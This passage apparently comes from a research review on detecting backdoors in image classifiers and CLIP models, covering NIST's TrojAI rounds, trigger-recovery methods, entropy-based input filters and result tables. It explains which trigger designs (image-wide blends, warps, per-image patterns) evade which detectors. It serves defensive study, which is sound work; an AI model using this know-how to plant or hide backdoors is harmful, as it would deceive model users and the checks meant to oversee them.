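In round 1, NIST found no strong link between how well detectors did and polygon size, the share of poisoned images, or the network design. But Wang and colleagues found that their index failed to detect large enough squares. The two results may be compatible, because the largest polygons in round 1 covered about a quarter of the sign, and so a smaller share of the whole picture, while the undetected squares on traffic signs covered more than 19% of the picture.

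NIST recorded each polygon's colour and number of sides but did not vary them systematically, and it had no matching set of models with plain squares. The scores therefore measure how well detectors perform on random polygons, but not how much harder or easier plain squares would have been.

### The pass mark

Each team's program gave a probability p that each hidden model had a backdoor. NIST scored the answers with cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all the models, so lower scores are better. A program that always answers p = 0.5 scores ln 2, or 0.693, and a program that answers p = 0.99 for a clean model scores 4.6 on that model.

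The pass mark was 0.3465, half the score a program would get by always answering 50%. A program that always gave the right answer a probability of 71% would just pass.

The five entries that had passed round 1 were then tested on another set of unseen models. TrojAI (2020) reported in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* that three passed again. The best scored 0.225, with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weakest scored 0.414, with an AUC of 0.89. Random polygons did not prevent detection, although it is unclear from the announcement which entries searched for a trigger.

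One of the three passes probably used trigger recovery. It came from the Perspecta team, and notes on the team's code, in a copy posted by jiachengyu, list its AUC as 0.91 and its cross-entropy as 0.30 on the original test models. Reese and colleagues report the same figures for a trigger-recovery method from Purdue University, which was later part of that team.

### Looking for a trigger in one piece

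Some teams adapted the search to the kind of trigger they expected. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced TopoTrigger, which keeps the mask and pattern of Wang and colleagues but steers the search towards masks that form a single piece. It does this because a sticker is in one place, whereas a search with only a size penalty often returns specks scattered over the picture.

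A mask's pieces are called connected components. Two filled pixels belong to the same component if a path of neighbouring filled pixels joins them. Components are easy to count when every mask value is 0 or 1, but during the search the values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so Hu and colleagues need a measure that works for partly filled pixels.

They treat the mask as a landscape in which each pixel's value is its height. Suppose that water covers the landscape and slowly drains away. The highest peak appears first, as an island, and other islands appear as the water falls to the level of their peaks. When the water uncovers the lowest point on the best route between two islands, they merge. A peak that rises far above the level at which it merges is a distinct piece, and one that barely rises above it is only a ripple. The penalty is:

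Σ (height of peak − height at which it merges)²

The sum covers every peak except the most prominent one. If a mask has one peak of 0.9, another of 0.6 and values of 0.1 between them, the second peak adds (0.6 − 0.1)², or 0.25. The optimiser can remove this penalty by lowering the second peak or raising the values between the two peaks, and either change leaves the mask in one piece.

This suits irregular polygons because a mask in a single piece has no penalty, whatever its outline, whereas *TABOR*'s scatter penalty grows with the length of the outline. However, Hu and colleagues also penalise the mask's size and its spread in each direction, which slightly favours compact shapes.

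The preference would handicap the method against a scattered trigger. Eight separate pixels with the original picture visible between them count as eight pieces, but a solid square with a black-and-white checkerboard on it counts as one, because the colours belong to the pattern and not to the mask. All of TrojAI's polygons are in one piece, so its rounds did not test the method's main assumption.

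The second addition makes the search return several different candidates. To save time, Hu and colleagues search for a pattern that makes the model output any wrong label, rather than fixing a target label for each search. The search may then settle on the easiest wrong label and never reach the attacker's, so they run it three times and reward each new candidate for differing from the earlier ones in position, shape or colour.

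Finally, they measure each candidate's size, position, number of pieces and effect on the model, and give these measurements to a small network that classifies the model as clean or backdoored. They train this network on other TrojAI models already known to be clean or backdoored.

### How much the additions helped

Hu and colleagues compared TopoTrigger with earlier methods on the four TrojAI rounds and on 200 models of their own for each of two simpler datasets, which had square triggers. The table gives the average AUC.

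| Models | Triggers | Search by Wang and colleagues | TABOR | TopoTrigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Squares | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Squares | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| TrojAI round 1 | Polygons | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 2 | Polygons or filters | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| TrojAI round 3 | Polygons or filters | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| TrojAI round 4 | Several, some with conditions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

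The older methods in this comparison could perform poorly even when the trigger had a regular outline. The original search did little better than guessing on TrojAI's irregular polygons, but it also scored only 0.57 on MNIST models with square triggers, a kind it had handled well in its inventors' tests. TABOR did as well on the polygons of round 1 as on the squares in CIFAR-10.

The design of the TrojAI models offers other explanations. If a trigger works on only one class, the argument that the infected label must have a small mask no longer holds. This cannot explain round 1, in which the triggers worked on every class. In that round, the index for finding an unusually small mask was based on only five labels. The sign's position also varied between pictures, while the search uses a mask with a fixed position.

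In round 4, with 800 labelled models to learn from, the full method had an AUC of 0.92. Removing only the penalty on separate pieces lowered this to 0.89, and changing only the number of candidates, from several to one, lowered it to 0.85. The drop of 0.03 is no larger than the variation between repeated tests on different subsets of the models. But the penalty raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.06 at all six training set sizes that Hu and colleagues tried, so the benefit is probably real, if modest. The penalty also shortened the search from about 50 steps to about 30.

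Learning from labelled models made a much larger difference. When Hu and colleagues judged their recovered triggers with a median-based index, as Wang and colleagues do, the AUC in round 4 was 0.63, against 0.58 for the original search. They call the results of all methods in this setting unsatisfactory. With 25 labelled models, the full method reached 0.77. A defender who has downloaded a single network seldom has even 25 similar, correctly labelled models with similar triggers, so the headline scores are too optimistic for that situation.

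### A square in place of the polygon

The most direct evidence about outlines comes from work on a simpler detector. In *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one property of the attacker's trigger at a time and measured how often the altered trigger still worked on backdoored TrojAI models.

| Property changed | How often the trigger still worked |
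|---|---|
| Location | 100% |
| Shape | 80% to 100% |
| Colour | 0% to 100% |
| Size | 0% to 100% |

The result for location applies to moves within a certain area of the picture. The findings on rotation are contradictory. The text describes rotation as unimportant, but the table gives it the same range as colour and size, 0% to 100%.

Because the shape mattered so little, Zhang and colleagues built a detector that replaces every possible polygon with a square bounding box, which they chose after examining about 1,000 possible triggers. The detector stamps plain squares on clean pictures, in nine sizes and a randomly chosen colour, and counts how many sizes make the model confidently output a wrong label. It needs no optimisation or access to the network's internals. They found that a threshold of three sizes best separated backdoored models from clean ones.

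The colour does not have to be exact either. A single random colour exposed 54.14% of the backdoored models. If each new colour were an independent attempt, four colours would expose 1 − (1 − 0.5414)⁴, or about 96%. But in a test on 100 models, overall accuracy peaked at four colours and then fell, because each extra colour gave clean models another chance to trigger a false alarm.

On 75 polygon models and 75 clean ones, the AUC was 0.95. On 288 further models from round 3, which also included photo filters, the AUC was 0.90 and the cross-entropy was 0.318. That cross-entropy meets the pass mark, but with a margin of error of 0.075, the true value could miss it. Zhang reports second place among 16 teams in that round. The detector took about 20 minutes per model. Zhang and colleagues say that the search by Wang and colleagues did not work on these models at all, but they publish no score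 for it. Hu and colleagues measured a score of 0.61 for that search on the same round.

If a square of about the right size and colour activates a backdoor planted with a nine-sided polygon, the attacker gains little from the more complex shape. These networks seem to have learned to respond to a patch of roughly that colour and size on the sign more than to a particular outline.

The training pictures may partly explain why the networks tolerated a square substitute. NIST rotated them by up to 30 degrees, rescaled them, and showed the signs from different angles, so the polygon's outline varied from picture to picture. Li and colleagues found that a backdoor tolerates altered triggers better if the poisoned training pictures vary in the same ways. A network trained on an irregular trigger with exactly the same pixels every time might be less tolerant of a square substitute, but TrojAI's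 rounds did not test this.

The detector is also closely tailored to these triggers, since Zhang and colleagues knew the range of sizes and that every polygon had one flat colour. Results with a plain square do not show whether the detector would work on a patch of mixed colours, for which no single colour may be close enough. The experiment therefore separates outline from colour quite well, but does not support extending the result to noise.

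### When only the exact patch works

The programme's later object-detection rounds show that backdoors can be much less tolerant of inexact triggers. The models in these rounds had to locate and name several objects in a scene, and the polygons came to include textures. Reese and colleagues describe ODSCAN, a trigger recovery method from Purdue University for such models. It uses the triggers' irregular shape to guide the search, restricting it to polygons but letting the optimiser adjust their outline.

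ODSCAN had to handle backdoors that respond only to a very specific patch. Even when the search was restricted to polygons, the recovered trigger often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. A search that requires a 99% success rate, like the one by Wang and colleagues, would have to enlarge its mask or fail on such a model. ODSCAN accepts the weaker triggers and also checks the model's confidence in each detected object.

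On 594 models from two rounds, ODSCAN classified 94% correctly on average, compared with 61% for six methods adapted from image classification. Trigger texture or outline alone can't explain the gap, because the older methods also struggled with the number of objects and locations to search. Some took an average of 50 hours per model, while the limit in one round was ten minutes.

### Photo filters

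The filters in rounds 2 and 3 imitate those in photo-sharing apps. One makes the picture black and white, another adds a pinkish pastel tone, and a third gives strong colours with a sepia tint. The filters have no outline and violate the assumption that a trigger is small.

The formula of Wang and colleagues can express some filters, but only with a large mask. A 30% tint over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a mask with a size of 0.3 × 50,176, or about 15,000, while a polygon that covers 5% of the picture needs about 2,500. The formula can't express other filters, such as conversion to black and white, in which a pixel's new red value depends on its old red, green and blue values. The formula can only mix the old red value with a fixed amount of new red.

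Hu and colleagues therefore search for filters separately. They optimise a very small network in place of a mask and pattern. The network takes a pixel's colour and position and returns a new colour. Eight searches produce eight different candidates, which the final classifier uses together with the candidate polygons. Hu and colleagues do not publish separate scores for polygons and filters.

Zhang and colleagues' detector scored an AUC of 0.933 on models with filter triggers, slightly below the 0.95 for polygons. But it had a great advantage, because it was given the five possible filters and only had to apply each one to clean pictures. This is closer to checking a list than to recovering an unknown trigger. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that no filter activated a polygon backdoor, but a plain polygon sometimes activated a filter backdoor, so some of the filter models may have been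 detectable without the list.

The overall scores also did not clearly drop when filters were introduced. The table gives the AUC of the three teams whose trigger-recovery results Reese and colleagues report, with cross-entropy in brackets.

| Round | Triggers | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polygons | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| 2 | Polygons or filters | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
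| 3 | Polygons or filters | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| 4 | Several, some with conditions | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
| September 2022 | Patches | – | 0.86 (0.48) | – |

Purdue's score was almost the same in every round it entered. SRI, whose researchers helped develop TopoTrigger, had its lowest score in a round with patches and no filters. That round had models with up to 120 classes and included transformers, a different family of network, so the patches may not have caused the low score. The table can't isolate the effect of filters because the rounds differed in many ways and the teams kept improving their programs. It does show that trigger recovery remained useful against filters, at least for teams that prepared for them.

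Results depended heavily on the method. Indiana ranked the models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was always above 0.693, which is worse than a program would score by answering 50% every time. Indiana must have been very confident in some wrong answers.

### False alarms and slow searches

Clean models caused as much trouble as elaborate triggers, because a network can learn a shortcut from ordinary training data that lets a small patch change its output even though nobody planted a backdoor. TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) cites concerns over false positives as one reason for moving on from round 2, and adversarial training was meant to make these weaknesses rarer. Purdue's and SRI's scores both rose slightly in round 3.

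Purdue also developed a check called Ex-Ray, which Reese and colleagues describe. When a search finds a pattern that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs, Ex-Ray compares the neurons affected by the pattern with the neurons that normally distinguish the two signs. If they are mostly the same neurons, the pattern probably just imitates a speed-limit sign, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. Adding Ex-Ray to Wang and colleagues' search improved its accuracy by 25%.

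Results from K-Arm, another Purdue method, give some support to the original worry that an optimiser may not reach the trigger in time. K-Arm searches in short rounds, each on the label that looks most promising based on how small its mask is and how fast the mask is shrinking. In one TrojAI model, the target label had the smallest mask after a single round. In another, the target label's mask was larger than many others until it stood out in the fifth round. A search that stopped before then would have missed that backdoor. Reese and colleagues don't say whether the second model's trigger was more complicated than the first one's.

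### The programme's verdict on trigger recovery

TrojAI's rounds included some on text, game-playing agents and malware. Reese and colleagues report that trigger recovery performed acceptably in more than half of all rounds. They also report that it has difficulty with complex triggers, triggers that adapt, several triggers for the same label, and triggers that resemble harmless patterns in the data.

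An irregular outline alone does not make a trigger "complex" in the sense of this list. The stated reason is that recovery assumes a trigger that stays the same and has a small, consistent effect on the features inside the network, and a lopsided polygon in one flat colour can meet both conditions. The warning about several triggers is also hard to check against the image rounds. Purdue and SRI scored at least 0.90 in round 4, where some models had more than one trigger, but these scores combine all the models, so the average could hide a weakness against one group.

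The best scores on the leaderboard may make the methods look somewhat better than they were. One of NIST's tables lists each team's entry with the lowest cross-entropy, and a team that submits many versions will sometimes do well by luck. According to jiachengyu's posted notes, the round 2 entry from Perspecta and its partners met the pass mark on the test models, with a cross-entropy of 0.32, but missed it on the models held back until the end, with 0.38.

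The scores measure only how well a program detects whether a model has a backdoor. If the trigger is a nine-sided polygon, a program gets full credit for flagging the model even if it reconstructed a square, or if it noticed that the recovered patterns look suspicious without finding the right one. Hu and colleagues show pictures in which TopoTrigger's candidates are more compact than those of other methods, but an AUC of 0.92 is possible even if many reconstructions are poor.

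For the same reason, the detection rounds don't show whether unlearning with a recovered polygon would remove the backdoor. NIST opened a separate round for repairing image classifiers in June 2024. Reese and colleagues report that pruning weights in backdoored models left an attack success rate of 24% and lowered accuracy on clean images to 71%. A method from SRI that corrects the network's internal activations left an attack success rate of 7% and an accuracy of 96%. Neither method uses a recovered trigger.

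## Triggers that cover the image or change with the input

Wang and colleagues' method searches for one small pattern that works on every image. Noisy squares fit that description and single-coloured polygons come close, but many later triggers do not fit it. Some cover the whole image, often faintly, and others change each image differently.

### A faint pattern on every pixel

The simplest image-wide trigger is a blend. The attacker mixes a second picture, or a sheet of random noise, into every pixel:

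x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·τ

Here x is the clean picture, τ is the second picture or the noise, and α sets how strongly τ shows. This is the formula defenders use in their search, with every mask value set to α. The search can therefore represent a blended trigger exactly, even one made of random noise.

Like photo filters, blended triggers are hard to detect because their masks are large. With α = 0.2, a blend over a 32 × 32 pixel picture has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, more than three times the median in the public traffic-sign model. Even if the search recovered the attacker's exact blend in a similar model, the anomaly index would not flag it.

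Mask size describes a blend poorly because it adds up strength over area, so many slight changes can count for more than a few large ones. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured this on CIFAR-10, using a blended picture rather than noise. With each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, the blend changed a picture by a total of 230, about 17 times the 13.2 for a small patch. But the patch's largest change to any single value was 0.811, about four times the blend's 0.191.

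An image-wide trigger can also have a small mask if it is faint enough. Suppose an attacker brightens or darkens every pixel by 3/255, or about 1%. For a pixel of medium brightness, mixing in about 2.4% of white or black has the same effect, so the mask size for a 32-by-32 picture is only about 24.

### Searching for more than a pattern of pixels

With some triggers, the attacker applies the same rule to every picture but the pixels change differently in each one, so no fixed pattern of colours can reproduce the trigger. A warp shifts parts of the picture slightly, so that each pixel takes its new value from a neighbour. This changes almost nothing in a patch of plain sky but a lot along the edge of a wing. Reducing the number of colour levels rounds every colour up or down by an amount that depends on the original colour.

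*UNICORN* extends the search to such triggers by adding a translation step to the usual formula:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, where the method applies the mask m and pattern t, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the original formula. With a suitable φ, a change that looks different on every image can become a fixed pattern in the new representation. A defender doesn't know the right φ in advance, so the method trains two neural networks in place of φ and φ⁻¹, together with the mask and pattern.

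This gives the search so much freedom that, without limits, the two networks could repaint every picture as an aeroplane. The method therefore requires that translating a picture into the new representation and back returns nearly the same picture, that the mask covers no more than about 10% of that representation, and that the altered picture still resembles the original.

Another constraint uses the fact that once a planted trigger has put a few internal features into a particular state, the other features barely affect the output. The method looks for a small set of features in the last convolutional layer, keeps the values that a candidate trigger gives them, and takes the other features from a different image. If the model still outputs the target label, the candidate behaves like a planted trigger. Removing this constraint cut the average success rate of the recovered triggers from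 94.25% to 64.56% in one network.

The table shows how often each method's recovered trigger worked on new images in 18-layer models trained on CIFAR-10. The defender had ten clean images per class.

| Attacker's trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | TABOR | TopoTrigger | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small yellow patch | 92.40% | 89.47% | 94.57% | 92.48% | 99.61% |
| Blended picture | 90.75% | 88.24% | 90.32% | 91.74% | 99.74% |
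| Image-wide wave pattern | 89.69% | 91.32% | 86.93% | 89.33% | 99.17% |
| "1977" photo filter | 63.63% | 65.28% | 68.69% | 69.94% | 96.54% |
| "Kelvin" photo filter | 67.46% | 63.54% | 65.02% | 67.24% | 94.57% |
| "Moon" photo filter | 73.93% | 72.93% | 68.01% | 70.87% | 97.50% |
| Warp | 61.90% | 62.50% | 64.86% | 62.06% | 99.95% |
| Fewer colour levels | 55.83% | 59.84% | 49.01% | 60.18% | 99.33% |

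In these models, the four older methods did nearly as well on the blended picture and the wave pattern, which cover every pixel, as on the patch. Their success rates fell sharply only for triggers whose effect on a pixel depends on the input image.

A separate test measured whether each method detected the backdoor, not just whether it found a working pattern. Out of 20 backdoored models for each kind of trigger, Neural Cleanse flagged 19 with patches, 8 with warps and 2 with a photo filter, while UNICORN flagged 19, 18 and 20, respectively. Each method also flagged one of 20 clean models. The test did not include blended triggers, so it does not show whether the index would have flagged them.

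The new method did much worse in a later test. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, ran it on CIFAR-10 models trained with far fewer poisoned images. It identified the target label in 54% of trials with small patches and 56% with warps, and raised a false alarm in 48% of trials on clean models. They attribute the low detection rates to the small amount of poisoning, which was 0.1% of the images for the patches, compared with 5% in the original test. The amount of poisoning can't explain the false alarms, because clean models are trained without poisoned images.

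The cause may be that the method can change a picture in many ways. A search that can make more kinds of changes is more likely to find one that works for an uninfected label. UNICORN flags any label whose recovered trigger works on more than 90% of pictures, so it would count such a change as a backdoor.

### Small masks from image-wide noise

The most direct evidence on image-wide noise comes from *CLIP-Inspector*. In the CLIP classifiers it examines, a small added network adjusts each class's text description to suit the image. The attacker trains only this network, so the backdoor is in it rather than in the much larger image and text encoders.

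The paper tests four triggers. The blended trigger is clearly visible random noise on every pixel. The trigger from the BadCLIP attack also covers the whole picture but changes no colour value by more than 4/255. The third trigger faintly changes 1,600 scattered pixels, about 3% of the picture, and the fourth slightly warps the picture. The table gives the size of the mask that Neural Cleanse recovered for the target label in one model per trigger. It also shows how many of ten models, each trained on a different dataset, had their target label correctly identified.

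| Trigger | Mask recovered by Neural Cleanse | Target found by Neural Cleanse | Target found by CLIP-Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 9,875 | – | – |
| Blended noise | 575 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Scattered faint pixels | 2,861 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Faint image-wide pattern | 3,836 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Warp | 4,896 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Although the noise covered every pixel, it gave by far the smallest mask. CLIP's images have about 50,000 pixels, and the noise changed some colour values by at least 40/255, so the attacker's own trigger would need a mask size of at least 7,900. Neural Cleanse found a working pattern with a mask less than a tenth that size.

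A simplified calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose that every pixel adds evidence for the target label in proportion to its mask value. A blend with α = 0.2 over 10,000 pixels has a total mask size of 2,000. If the 200 most influential pixels count five times as much as the average pixel, then completely replacing only those pixels supplies half the blend's evidence with a tenth of its mask size. Half may well be enough, since a backdoor that works almost every time probably supplies more evidence than it needs. Real networks don't just add up evidence from separate pixels, but the size penalty still pushes the search towards the most influential parts of the image.

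Replacing the trigger with a few strongly changed pixels is harder when the trigger is faint. A network that has learned to respond to a change of 4/255 may respond quite differently to a pixel with a completely different colour. *CLIP-Inspector* similarly argues that searches favouring small masks tend to push a few pixels to extreme values, and so fail to reconstruct a faint pattern.

Neural Cleanse identified only two of the ten noise backdoors, which is odd given how small its mask was in the example. The example was probably typical. On a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original, pictures with its recovered triggers averaged 0.94 across the ten noise models, compared with 0.51 for pictures with the attacker's noise. The search had generally found a slight change that activated the backdoor.

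The failures therefore more likely come from the comparison between labels. Neural Cleanse also flagged 24 uninfected labels in those ten models, which suggests that the masks for uninfected labels were often small too. Guo and colleagues had found the same weakness with patches.

### A search without a mask

CLIP-Inspector itself does without a mask. It looks for a single set of shifts, δ, that it can add to the colour values of every picture, and allows no shift above 4/255. Within that limit, it makes the following gap as large as possible, averaged over the pictures:

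score of the tested label on x + δ − highest score of any other label on x + δ

Like MESA, the method compares success rates instead of mask sizes. It also takes into account how large a gap the search achieved. On models trained to recognise everyday objects, the shifts recovered for the target label worked on 99% of pictures for the noise backdoor and 73% for the warp. In the clean model, shifts recovered for the same label worked on 8%.

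The search needs only one pass through 1,000 unlabelled pictures, which can show unrelated subjects. It correctly classified 47 of 50 models as clean or backdoored, with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. The three errors were on datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, where the classifiers separated some classes poorly.

It found all ten noise backdoors even though the attacker's noise was at least ten times stronger than the limit on the search, so a defender apparently doesn't have to guess the strength of an image-wide trigger correctly. The method also found backdoors planted in CLIP's image encoder. Random noise had the highest anomaly score there at 6.15, compared with 5.93 for a triangle and 4.38 for written text. Each pattern was tested on only one model, so the order could be chance, but the noise clearly gave the backdoor no extra protection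 from detection.

The recovered shifts are also useful for repairing the network. The table shows the attack's average success over the ten datasets before and after several kinds of retraining. The last three columns show the results of unlearning with different patterns.

| Trigger | Before | Clean pictures only | With random noise | With shifts recovered for a wrong label | With shifts recovered for the target label |
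|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended noise | 99.7% | 87.3% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 7.6% |
| Faint image-wide pattern | 99.0% | 85.2% | 73.3% | 60.3% | 7.6% |
| Scattered faint pixels | 66.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Warp | 92.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 70.0% | 5.3% |

Unlearning with the right shifts brought every attack's success rate below 10%, and accuracy on clean pictures either rose or fell by less than half a percentage point. The controls make this convincing for three of the four triggers. The exception is the scattered pixels, because that backdoor was weak to begin with and any retraining removed it.

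In the random-noise column, retraining with noise the defender made up more than halved the success of the noise backdoor but did little against the warp. A noise trigger may be hard for a person to describe, but the defender in this test could partly imitate it without recovering the trigger.

### Taking a class's own features out of the search

A search for a pattern that the network classifies as "cat" may return something that looks like a cat. Qiu and colleagues saw this more often in deeper networks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Isolate Trigger* that Neural Cleanse tends to produce faces instead of triggers on models that recognise people. A strong patch may still stand out from such patterns, but a faint or variable trigger could easily go unnoticed among them.

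Yang and colleagues address this with class subspace orthogonalization, which steers the search away from a class's ordinary features. They motivate it with a simple classifier that scores a picture y as w·y for each class, where w is the class's list of weights. In some such classifiers, a class's weights are a weighted sum of its training pictures. The training pictures for an uninfected class are all clean, but those for the target label include pictures with the trigger, so its weights have an ordinary part and a part that comes from the trigger.

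An ordinary search looks for the y of a fixed length with the highest score. A class with very distinctive features can then score as high as the target label and hide it. Suppose instead that y must be perpendicular to all the clean training pictures of the class under test, which means that its product with each of them is zero. An uninfected class has weights made only of those pictures, so its score is exactly zero. For the target label, the ordinary part also drops out, but some of the trigger part remains:

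highest score = ‖b⊥‖ > 0

Here b⊥ is the part of the triggered pictures' contribution that the clean pictures cannot account for. In this idealised case, only the infected label scores above zero.

A deep network is more complicated, so the method approximates the rule with a penalty. It uses ten clean pictures of each class to identify the internal features the network needs to recognise that class. It then penalises the search whenever an altered picture's features point in a similar direction to those features. The rest of Neural Cleanse stays the same.

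Yang and colleagues tested this on ten models for each trigger and ran every search five times. They poisoned roughly the smallest share of images that still gave a high attack success rate, which makes detection harder. The table shows the percentage of trials in which Neural Cleanse identified the right target label, first on its own and then with the penalty. For clean models, it shows the percentage in which Neural Cleanse found no backdoor.

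| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 72 → 70 | 62 → 74 | 10 → 28 |
| Small random patch | 90 → 100 | 72 → 82 | 100 → 100 |
| Small random patch at 20% strength | 82 → 100 | 54 → 90 | 86 → 100 |
| Faint image-wide checkerboard | 100 → 100 | 90 → 100 | 74 → 84 |
| Warp | 26 → 54 | 72 → 78 | 38 → 36 |
| New pattern for each picture | 44 → 74 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 12 |
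| Fewer colour levels | 0 → 18 | 100 → 100 | 30 → 44 |

The penalty helped in most cases, and helped a great deal with the faint patch on traffic signs. But false alarms remained common on TinyImageNet, where Neural Cleanse flagged 90% of the trials on clean models without the penalty and 72% with it. A defender could not rely on an alarm there, no matter how often the method finds real backdoors.

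The checkerboard trigger changed pixels by only 3/255 across the whole image, but plain Neural Cleanse still found it in every CIFAR-10 trial. This fits the arithmetic for faint patterns, which gives a mask of about 24. However, the result depends on the models. In a 2026 test, a faint image-wide checkerboard had anomaly indices of 0.96 and 1.12, well below the threshold of 2. Even in the models of Yang and colleagues, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 70% when the checkerboard worked on pictures from only one class.

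### Patterns that differ from picture to picture

The search did worst overall on two kinds of trigger that change with the picture. In one kind, a generator network makes a new pattern for each picture. Neural Cleanse can succeed against this kind only if the backdoor also responds to something fixed, perhaps a feature that the patterns share. This evidently happened in some of the CIFAR-10 models but almost none of the TinyImageNet models.

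The penalty on ordinary features also has a limit here, because it assumes that a trigger activates different features from those of the target class. Yang and colleagues measured how similar triggered images were to the target class in a late layer of CIFAR-10 models. The similarity was 0.32 for the small random patch and 0.58 for the patterns drawn for each image, so the penalty may suppress part of these image-specific triggers along with the ordinary features. This can't explain every weak result, since the similarity for warps was only 0.33.

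A trigger that changes the pixels only slightly can still have a large effect inside the network. In measurements by Tajalli and colleagues, a warp changed CIFAR-10 pictures by a total of 46.5, about a fifth as much as the blended picture did. But with 5% of the training data poisoned, the warp's strongest effect on any channel of the last convolutional layer was 10.7, compared with 3.9 for a patch. The warp had a larger effect than the patch on all four datasets.

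Detectors that do not look for a fixed pattern have more success with these triggers. MMBD, for example, searches for any input that makes the model prefer one label to the others by an unusually wide margin. Yang and colleagues report that, with the penalty added and 10% of the images poisoned, MMBD identified the target label in 96% of CIFAR-10 trials for warps and 96% for patterns drawn for each picture.

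Triggers that change randomly with each input have also evaded several detectors from 2019, but every label in those models had a backdoor. The anomaly index becomes unreliable when many labels are infected, so these results are weak evidence that randomness alone prevents detection.

The CIFAR-10 trials show more clearly that changing the pixels differently on each picture hid a trigger much better than choosing a random pattern and keeping it fixed. Neural Cleanse found the small patch, whose random pattern was the same on every picture, in 90% of trials, although only 0.1% of the training images carried it. It found warps in 26% of trials and patterns made separately for each picture in 44%, even though Yang and colleagues had poisoned fifty times as many images for those attacks.

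## Noise triggers and filters for incoming images

A defender who can't recover a trigger may still be able to detect it by checking each incoming image. Wang and colleagues' activation filter checks images this way and missed almost no noisy square triggers, but it needs a recovered trigger to identify which neurons to monitor. Other defences don't need one, so an attacker can't evade them just by making the trigger hard to reconstruct. Random colours would have to help in some other way, such as by making the trigger's effect less consistent.

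Judging a filter requires both its miss rate, which is the share of triggered images it accepts, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images it rejects.

### Overlaying other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) filters incoming images by exploiting the main strength of an ordinary trigger, which is that it works on almost any picture. The filter makes copies of the incoming image, 100 in most of the paper's tests, and overlays a different clean picture on each. Overlaying a ship on a clean photo of a dog confuses the classifier. But if the dog photo carries a trigger, the classifier should keep predicting the target label, whatever picture is overlaid.

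The filter measures this confusion as entropy. If y(n,i) is the probability that the classifier gives to class i for copy n, and N is the number of copies, the entropy of the incoming image is:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ y(n,i) · log₂ y(n,i)

With ten classes, a copy has an entropy of 0 if the classifier gives one class a probability of 100%, and log₂ 10, or about 3.32, if it gives all ten the same probability. If the classifier gives a typical copy of a clean image a 50% chance of being a dog, 30% a ship and 20% a cat, the entropy is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.49. For a copy of a triggered image, it might give the target label 99% and split the remaining 1% equally between the other nine classes, which makes the entropy about 0.11.

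The formula averages a classifier's uncertainty about each copy and doesn't compare labels across copies. If the classifier confidently gave every copy a different label, the entropy would be close to zero and the filter would wrongly reject the image.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. In one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If these values are normally distributed, rejecting every image with entropy below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27, should give a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

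Gao and colleagues tested the filter on five models, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the filter missed 1.85% of the digits with a nine-pixel square. It missed no triggered images in the other four models, whose triggers were a heart as large as the whole digit image, a small and a large pattern on CIFAR-10, and the same small pattern on traffic signs. Gao and colleagues write that the miss rate was below 1% in every case at this setting, but their result for the digit square contradicts this.

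Digits without a trigger had an average entropy of only about 0.19, which left a smaller margin for telling them apart from triggered ones. When Gao and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the filter missed 1.5% of the digits with a heart trigger but still none of the triggered colour pictures.

Trigger size, which can defeat the anomaly index, made little difference to the filter. A cartoon cat blended over the whole picture at 30% strength had an attack success rate of 99.98%, and one entropy threshold separated all the clean images from all the triggered ones. The gap was narrow, as the lowest clean entropy was 0.0035 and the highest triggered entropy was 0.0024. The filter also worked on faint triggers. When the small CIFAR-10 pattern was at 10% strength, it missed 0.10% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

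The filter also worked on a model with a separate trigger for each of its ten labels, a case where the anomaly index becomes unreliable. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the highest miss rate for any label was 0.1%. The check delays every prediction. With ten copies, it added about 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 the classifier needed for the image itself.

### When the overlay hides the trigger

None of these triggers was random noise. The entropy formula doesn't depend on the trigger's colours, so a noisy square should keep the entropy low as long as the backdoor still works with another picture on top. But mixing two pictures in equal parts halves the contrast within the trigger and adds unrelated colours to it. A backdoor that tolerates inexact colours should still work, but one that responds only to a precise pattern might not.

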